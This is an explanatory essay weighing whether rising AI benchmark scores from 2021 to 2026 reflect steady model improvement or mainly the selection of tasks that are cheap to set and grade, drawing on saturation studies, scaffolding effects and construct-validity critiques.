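# Do rising AI benchmark scores show steady improvement, or only which tasks are easy to test?

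## What AI benchmarks are and how the tests changed from 2021 to 2026

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks in this debate test large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and answer requests with text, code or commands. When a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks. Investors, journalists and governments use these scores to judge how fast the technology is advancing.

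From 2021 to 2026, the scores of frontier models (the most capable models at the time of their release) rose on nearly every widely used benchmark. During those years, researchers also replaced tests that had become too easy for the best models with harder ones, and they favoured tasks that were easy to set, run and grade. Some people see steady improvement in the scores, others see mainly a record of which tasks are easy to test, and a third group thinks the improvement is real but that nobody can tell how fast it is.

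### How a benchmark score is made

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. One of them concerns Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a program called Django's login function without a username, Django still queried its database. According to the report, the function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The model receives the text of the report and Django's code from before the repair, and must write a fix. Django's programmers fixed the problem by adding two lines that stop the function immediately if the username or password is missing.

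A program grades the model's work. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem comes with two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model solves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

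Because nobody has to read the model's code, this task is cheap to set, run and grade. Other kinds of grading cost more or give the tester less information. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe the main ones. On a multiple-choice test, a program can check which option the model rates as most probable. Human experts give the best judgments of long or open answers, but they are too slow and expensive for constant use. A second AI model can replace them cheaply, but its biases affect the score. Benchmark authors therefore have a reason to prefer questions with one checkable answer. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, note that benchmark authors pick questions that are clearly answerable and whose answers they can verify, rather than drawing questions at random from a field.

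The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. For the Django problem, the model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it open files, run commands and try again after a mistake. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that scaffolds have a very large effect on tests of this kind, especially for weaker models. It also reports that faults in the online services testers use to reach the models cause more errors than anything else. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it could validate on its own machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

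Some testers publish their full settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gives the instructions for FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The model may run Python code and use up to 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, but it must submit an answer after 660,000. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns zero. Developers often choose more favourable settings. For example, the tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, give the best score at any level of reasoning effort. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from rather different tests.

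### How the tests changed

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. The table lists seven well-known benchmarks in the order they appeared.

| Benchmark | Task | Appeared | Stopped separating the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 2024 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | March 2021 | 2025 |
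| HumanEval | Short Python functions to write from a description | 2021 | By 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | November 2023 | By May 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems | August 2024 | February 2026, when OpenAI dropped it |
| FrontierMath | 338 research-level mathematics problems in four tiers | November 2024 | Top score near 100% on the hardest tier in September 2026; other models still spread out |
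| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-written academic questions, some with images | January 2025 | Not yet |

The evidence for the last column is uneven. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes MMLU as the dominant general benchmark through 2023. MMLU's date in the column comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota that puts frontier models above 90% by 2024. The evidence is clearer for GPQA Diamond, where six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% in OpenAI's September 2026 table, a difference of about seven of the test's 198 questions.

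SWE-bench Verified ended for other reasons, while scores were still well short of 100%. OpenAI had engineers check 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description, so many valid repairs failed. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If sound solutions fail on all of those, the highest score a model could legitimately reach is around 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data included test problems or their solutions.

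FrontierMath shows that a test can change while its name stays the same. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the hardest tier with a score of 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the tier's 41 unpublished problems. (OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.) The other four models in OpenAI's table scored between 73% and 88%, so the tier could still rank them, but it can measure almost no improvement beyond Astra.

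Writers also define saturation differently, which changes the date a benchmark is said to saturate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 14 benchmarks, counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), on robots that handle objects, uses a lower bar, requiring that the best system be expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. By that standard, robot benchmarks that were hard at release lasted 7 to 21 months. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said that AI benchmarks in general usually last months, and very good ones a year or two.

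A benchmark's disappearance from launch announcements is weaker evidence. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other recent models have no published score on MMLU or MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. It warns that a developer may leave out a test because of its cost or because the result would be unflattering.

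Still, the tests that developers report have changed a great deal. In 2021 the standard tests looked like school and university exams, or very short programming exercises. The tables on OpenAI's September 2026 page cover computer use, office work, software engineering, laboratory science and breaking into software. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are among the few exam-style tests left. The tables omit MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified. They also omit SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended seven months earlier as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

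New tests also start much harder. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors built Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90% on tests like MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). They kept questions that the models they tried could not answer. El Filali and Bedar recommend that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark when it comes out, and they consider a test that starts at 80% no longer useful.

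### What predicts saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them chosen because they appeared in at least five of the model developers' own reports. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone has observed. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, it classifies the benchmark as stagnated, since a better kind of model might spread the scores out again.

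Their measure starts from the scores of the five best models. A benchmark is a sample of questions, so a small gap between two models can be luck. Akhtar and colleagues therefore divide the gap between the first score, s₁, and the fifth, s₅, by an estimate of the chance variation in that gap, SE. With n questions in the test:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

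The index runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the top models' scores are close together. On MATH-500, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That gap of 1.0 point, against a chance variation of 3.4 points, gave an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the chance variation was 9.3 points, which gave an index of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

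I would not lean hard on that "nearly half".

The formula divides by the square root of n, while the textbook version divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it also makes every gap look more like luck. With the textbook version, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to about 0.14, which counts as low. In their own check, switching formulas barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also measures only bunching, not the second half of the definition. LiveBench, a test that its makers refresh regularly, gets 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%.

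When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one statistical model, a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Saturation was higher in older tests and lower in larger ones. The effect of size is partly built in, because the saturation formula includes the number of questions, but longer tests can also detect smaller differences. The effect of age is modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and this trend, considered alone, was not statistically significant.

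Two common safeguards, private questions and free-form answers, made little difference to saturation. Keeping questions private is meant to stop models from learning them in training, but private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. The sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the matter. The evidence on answer format is firmer. There was no meaningful difference between 28 benchmarks with fixed options and 31 of similar age with free answers. Expert-written questions seemed to hold up better than crowdsourced ones of the same age. One expert-written example was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but by September 2026 OpenAI's table listed five models at 97.5% or more on its first version.

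Saturation is not necessarily a bad sign. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark measures an ability well, a full score may mean that models have mastered it. But a full score can also mean that the test has become too coarse to show models' remaining weaknesses, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Why the usual recipe stopped working

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes a recipe for reasoning tests that worked for several years. The tasks are text only, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts can do the tasks within several hours. GPQA followed this recipe and remained useful for an unusually long time. Epoch now considers the recipe obsolete because models have caught up with such tasks across science, mathematics and coding, and test writers who follow it will struggle to find questions that the best models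 get wrong.

It proposes giving up at least one of the ingredients. The first option is to add pictures. Epoch's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right, though the task seems to take a person well under half an hour. The second option is to set longer tasks, such as a series of card games in which a player has to improve from one game to the next, or a full-scale software project.

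Benchmark designers could also accept answers that are hard to grade and use existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Finally, a test can go beyond what human experts can do. Epoch has a collection of unsolved mathematics problems that are still easy to grade because a program can check a proposed solution.

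All of these tests take more time and money than older ones, and in May Epoch thought scores on all of them could still rise a lot. Some scores rose quickly. Epoch had mentioned ARC-AGI as arguably one of the visual tests worth pursuing, and by September OpenAI was reporting 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with two settings changed from the standard set-up, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

### Three claims inside "steady improvement"

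The statement that AI models have improved steadily over five years contains three separate claims, and they need different evidence.

The first claim is that later models are better than earlier ones. A single benchmark can support this if the testers treat both models alike and the newer one has not simply learned the answers.

High scores on tasks that are easy to test do not show whether a model has improved generally, however many such tasks there are. A model may get much better at repairing Python code that a program can check and hardly better at writing a legal opinion that a senior lawyer would sign.

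The third claim is that models improve about as much in one year as in the next. Testing this requires a unit of improvement, and percentage points are a poor one because going from 40% to 50% on a test may not take the same gain in ability as going from 85% to 95%. It also requires a measure that works for the whole period, and no benchmark in the table does. MMLU and MATH had stopped separating the best models by 2025, and Humanity's Last Exam did not exist before then, so anyone who draws one line from 2021 to 2026 has to join several tests together. A person can therefore accept the first two claims and still have no opinion on the third.

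## The view that models have steadily improved

Many people who follow AI closely accept all three claims, and some of them think the pace is rising. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), wrote that Silicon Valley was debating whether progress was exponential or even faster, while most other people were debating whether AI had plateaued. Todd thought an acceleration was possible but unproven, since much of the evidence came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos. But even if existing trends just continued, Todd expected something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) within three or four years.

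Todd drew on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, on a measure based on how long tasks take people, and on AI companies' revenue. The basic case for steady improvement needs only ordinary benchmark scores.

### Scores on tests that stayed the same

When successive generations of models take the same test, a rise in scores can't come from a change in the questions. The table shows leading models' scores on four tests over time.

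| Test | Scores of successive models |
|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | GPT-4 (March 2023) 1%; GPT-4o (May 2024) 6%; o1 (December 2024) 73%; GPT-5 (August 2025) 91% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) 0%; GPT-4o (2024) 5%; o3 preview (December 2024) 75.7%; Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 98.5%; GPT-6.2 (November 2026) 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grok 4 (2025) about 16%; GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 52.9%; GPT-5.6 (July 2026) 92.5%; GPT-6.2 (November 2026) 95.8% |
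| FrontierMath Tier 4 | First version: GPT-5 Pro (2025) 13%; GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) 31%. Corrected version: Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 88%; GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 97.6% |

OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Its scores here come from Epoch AI. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but more complex rules.

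Scores did not rise steadily on any of these benchmarks. On Mock AIME, OpenAI's models gained 5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 67 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose even more abruptly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, noted in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%, and called o3's result a "step-function increase". OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, which may explain part of the jump.

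A believer in steady improvement can reply that a gap of a few points means very little when nearly every question on a test is too hard for the models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 1% on Mock AIME, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, scored 3%. But on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, GPT-4 scored 92% and the Llama model scored 82%.

Scores near the top of a test can also hide differences between models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ten models from June to November 2026 with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2, scored 35% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, though some of that gap may come from the software the models ran in.

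A fixed test therefore gives good evidence only while models score between its floor and its ceiling. Epoch AI puts the time to saturation at one to three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On Mock AIME, OpenAI's models went from 6% to 91% in 15 months. That is strong evidence that the later models were better at competition mathematics, but only for a quarter of the five years in dispute.

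FrontierMath scores are also hard to compare over time because Epoch AI corrected many of the benchmark's questions in June 2026. On the first version of Tier 4, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and The Decoder reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Scores rose within each version, but the two versions don't contain exactly the same questions, so part of the rise from 31% to 88% may come from the correction rather than from better models.

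### Why unrelated tests rise together

Defenders of the view that models have steadily improved argue that scores on very different tests rise together, so the gains are not limited to one kind of question. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics test thus predicts its rank in another field nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second mathematics test.

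Principal components analysis takes this further. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible. This gives one number per model. It then finds a second number, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first number would account for nearly all the variation if one ability lay behind every score, but for little of it if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills.

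In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran this analysis in late 2025 on the scores behind Epoch's capabilities index. The first component, which he calls "General Capability", accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, with programming, computer-aided design and games in between.

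The second component was much smaller, and only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored higher on it for doing well at operating a computer and office tasks, and lower for doing well at understanding video and very hard mathematics. Burnham could not name the pattern until a colleague said "it's Claude", which led to the name "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

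Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

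That weakness was gone by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Anthropic may have invested in mathematics specifically, or the model may have improved at mathematics as part of a general gain. We cannot tell which from the scores.

Both explanations are compatible with broad improvement on the tasks that benchmarks cover, but they differ on the tasks that benchmarks leave out. In the deep world, a model that has improved on 40 benchmarks has probably also improved at work nobody tests, whereas in the contingent world there is no reason to expect that unless a developer has paid for that improvement.

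The analysis also has weaknesses as evidence for a single ability. Many models had not taken many of the tests, so Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests that span a long period. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, though neither causes the other.

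Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one, and it attributes the difference to analyses that include too narrow a range of tests. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits four skills instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. So the correlations are strong evidence that models improved on more than a few favoured tests, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

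### Harder tests, mastered in turn

Each test covers only a few years, but these periods overlap, and a model that has nearly mastered one test often does badly on the next. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on Mock AIME. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 91% on Mock AIME and 27% on the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers. By June 2026 Fable 5 had reached 87% on the corrected version. In a little over three years, the best models went from solving school word problems to solving problems that, according to Epoch AI, typically take a researcher in the field several hours.

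A series of high scores would prove little if each new test were no harder than the one it replaced. The paired scores show that these replacement tests were harder, at least for the models of the time. GPT-4, for example, scored lower on competition problems than on word problems.

The ARC series became harder without requiring expert knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the earlier tests' grids with simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under ARC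 Prize's standard conditions (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more actions than people even after it could finish the games. But with OpenAI's own settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

These sequences rank the tests by difficulty but don't measure the gaps between them, so nobody can tell from the scores whether the step from GSM8K to Mock AIME was larger or smaller than the step from Mock AIME to FrontierMath. Test designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so low starting scores are partly by design. The sequences therefore support the claim that models kept improving for longer than any single test could measure, but not that they improved by the same amount each year.

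### More computing and better software

Even on a fixed test, later models often get more computing time for each question and better software around them, so part of the rise in scores may not come from the models themselves.

Giving a model more attempts at each puzzle can raise its score substantially. When ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, it scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The cost rose from about $26 to about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

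However, extra attempts help less and less. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Going from one attempt to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Even the 46% overstates the model's practical ability, since somebody would have to pick out the right answer from among the wrong ones.

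The software around a model can matter as much. Chollet and colleagues report that a scaffold by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores improved so much that its main chart now leaves out the older results.

Better software can raise a model's score without making the run more expensive. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's standard scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, while writing a sixth as much.

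Five weeks later, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed its 99.9% with those two settings beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without them. That makes the gain look like 92 points, but it is 55 when both models use the standard scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* still called the 55-point gain "an enormous jump" and said it was the one the benchmark supports. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it either, because Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none". But that run cost nearly $50,000, against $26,000 at the maximum effort, so the comparison keeps the software the same but not the spending.

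Epoch AI's Mock AIME scores for Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, allow a longer comparison. Since February 2025, users have been able to let Sonnet "think", which means it writes out lengthy working before it answers. Epoch AI tested the later versions with and without thinking.

| Claude Sonnet version | Released | Thinking off | Up to 32,000 tokens of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | February 2024 | 3% | – |
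| 3.5 | June 2024 | 7% | – |
| 3.5, updated | October 2024 | 9% | – |
| 3.7 | February 2025 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | May 2025 | 29% | 71% |
| 4.5 | September 2025 | 36% | 78% |

The last version's best result is 75 points higher than the first version's score. With thinking off throughout, the gain is 33 points. Much of the 75-point gain therefore comes from more computing at run time, though scores rose with every version in both columns. The effects of run-time computing and better models can't be fully separated, because Anthropic had to improve the models through training so that they could use thinking well.

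These results cover one family of models on one test and stop in September 2025. The 32,000-token limit is a maximum, so later versions may have used more tokens than earlier ones. If Anthropic trained the later versions on similar competition problems, that training would also raise the figures in both columns.

The price of reaching a given score has dropped sharply. It would have stayed about the same if higher scores came only from costlier runs. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.51 a task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. That was ten points below the o3 preview, at about a fiftieth of the price. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 a task, nearly matching the score Gemini 3 Pro reached with Poetiq's scaffold at $31. David Roodman and Lynette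 Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Prices are only a rough guide to how much computing a model uses, since they also reflect cheaper chips and the companies' profit margins.

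## The view that the rise reflects which tasks can be tested

The scores cited as evidence of steady improvement all come from tasks that somebody could set and grade. Some researchers think this selection explains much of the rise. James Fodor of the University of Melbourne argues in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what language models can do in general, though he calls the progress of recent years "undeniable". A benchmark contains a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, and its score is useful only if it predicts how a model will do on similar tasks elsewhere. Fodor thinks benchmark designers have seldom checked that it does.

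On this view, the rising scores show progress on the kinds of tasks that people put into benchmarks. Progress on other tasks could be much slower without affecting the scores.

### Tests that claim to cover everything

Critics were making this argument before ChatGPT. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compared general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

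The benchmarks they criticized included GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. The creators gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing problems, complicated formats or "insufficient headroom", meaning that models already did too well. The eight or nine remaining tasks all asked the model to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". Microsoft nonetheless described its model's above-human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021 as a milestone toward general AI.

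Critics say these tests lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* headline that made that claim, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that a model can beat people on a test called "reading comprehension" without beating them at reading comprehension. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, warned that weak links between tasks and abilities lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research.

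Raji and colleagues think that adding more tasks won't help, just as adding more rooms wouldn't complete the museum. That seems too strong, because a sample doesn't have to contain everything. Pollsters can learn about millions of people by asking a thousand, but not if they ask whoever lives nearest. Benchmark authors have mostly chosen tasks in a similar way, by convenience.

### What a correct answer shows

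Even on the tasks a test includes, a model may reach the right answer by a method that works only on that test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), describes a program that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to recognise the chest drains doctors use to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The review draws on about 100 studies, but the reviewers looked for papers mainly about the faults of benchmarks, so it is a good guide to how benchmarks fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

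Fodor doubts that harder tests solve the problem. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones, but models scored about the same on both sets. Fodor takes this as a sign that models work differently from people and may rely on superficial rules of thumb. Fodor also objects that models may not need the insight mathematicians need to solve FrontierMath problems, and that the grader checks only the final number.

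The objection to FrontierMath has weakened since February 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the problems in the hardest tier, which it is very unlikely to have done by guessing. However, most mathematics doesn't end in one checkable number, so the score doesn't show how far the model's ability extends beyond such problems.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of a December 2025 keynote, Mitchell describes a test of whether models that solve a puzzle have found the intended rule. OpenAI's o3 and two other models had to solve a simpler version of the ARC grid puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When people produced the right grid, they also stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The text version of the puzzles uses digits to stand for colours, and one of Gemini's rules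 depended on the digits' numerical values, which a person looking at coloured squares would never see.

Accuracy alone overstated how well the models understood the puzzles, though they stated the right rule for most of their correct answers. Accuracy could also understate their understanding when they were given the puzzles as pictures, because they sometimes stated the right rule but failed by misjudging the size of the grid.

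### Only some tasks are cheap to grade

Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, says that basically all traditional benchmarks rely on a program to check the answers. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, adds that benchmarks outside mathematics, science and coding have been rare. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market and found that work on AI agents centres on programming, while most human labour and economic value are in other fields. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that found no medical benchmarks for the tasks clinicians most urgently wanted help with.

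Suppose a job has 100 tasks, and a program can check the results of 40 of them.

| Tasks | Success before | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 checkable tasks | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| 60 other tasks | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| All 100 tasks | 10% | 48% | 38 points |

A benchmark made from the checkable tasks, which are 40% of the job, rises by 80 points to 90%. Performance on the other 60% rises by 10 points, so the gain over the whole job is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 points. Nobody has cheated, and the 90% score is accurate, but the benchmark leaves out more than half of the job.

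The same selection can hide progress. Suppose the model next goes from 90% to 95% on the checkable tasks and from 20% to 60% on the others. The benchmark score rises by only 5 points, so progress seems to have nearly stopped, but success over the whole job rises by another 26 points.

There are reasons to expect AI models to do better on checkable tasks than on others, though how much better is an empirical question. One is that tasks that are easy to grade are often easier to do. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, let people and models submit drafts and see their scores. Fodor notes that people could make little use of this within the eight-hour limit, while models quickly tried many slightly different solutions.

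Epoch AI's MirrorCode gives models even more feedback. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, but it can run the original any number of times and compare the results. Adamczewski thinks this is part of why models can keep working productively on these tasks for so long. A lawyer drafting an opinion has no finished version to compare it with.

### Developers train on what a program can grade

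A program that can grade a model's answers on a test can also grade its answers during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best in fields where marking is easy and reliable, which are also the fields where benchmarks are easiest to build. Mathematics and programming therefore get a great deal of both training and testing.

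Fodor invokes Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Record scores bring publications, citations and media attention, so developers design and train their models with the benchmarks in mind. Similarly, people who practise for an IQ test get higher scores, but those scores predict less about how they will do on other tasks. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for models, because developers can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can prepare a student.

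But practice on gradable problems can also produce real skill. A model that has practised on huge numbers of software bugs may become good at fixing bugs in any program. Its score on a bug-fixing benchmark is then accurate, though it is weak evidence of how well the model does other work. The kind of coaching Fodor describes raises the score more than the skill. A chart of benchmark scores would look the same in either case, and telling them apart requires testing models on fresh questions or comparing models that have had equal preparation.

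Burnham is more optimistic than Fodor about how far scores generalise. Burnham argues that, unless the developer has cheated, a high score on GPQA Diamond shows that a model can answer other self-contained science questions at that level. Coding agents have also proved useful on work that doesn't closely resemble the benchmarks. Burnham concedes that this may be because AI companies train on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. If so, the improvement is real but limited to the kinds of task the companies train on.

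### Authors keep the questions that models fail

Choosing benchmark questions that current models get wrong can exaggerate how much newer models improve on current ones. The forum post *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* gives Humanity's Last Exam as an example.

Chance alone can produce this effect. In a second invented example, a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It fails about 500 on its first try, and the author keeps only those for the benchmark, so the model's starting score is 0%. When the same model tries those 500 questions again, it gets about 250 right, raising its score to 50% even though the model has not improved.

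The starting score of zero is also misleading, since the model had just answered half of the original questions correctly. A test made only of questions a model currently fails understates what the model can do.

The size of the jump depends on how consistent the model is. Let p be its chance of answering a given question correctly. Its expected score on the second try is

average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p)

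with both averages taken over the original 1,000 questions. When p is 0.5 for every question, the result is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 50%. A more consistent model might have a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. It would also fail about 500 on the first try, but its second score would be only 0.09 ÷ 0.5 = 18%.

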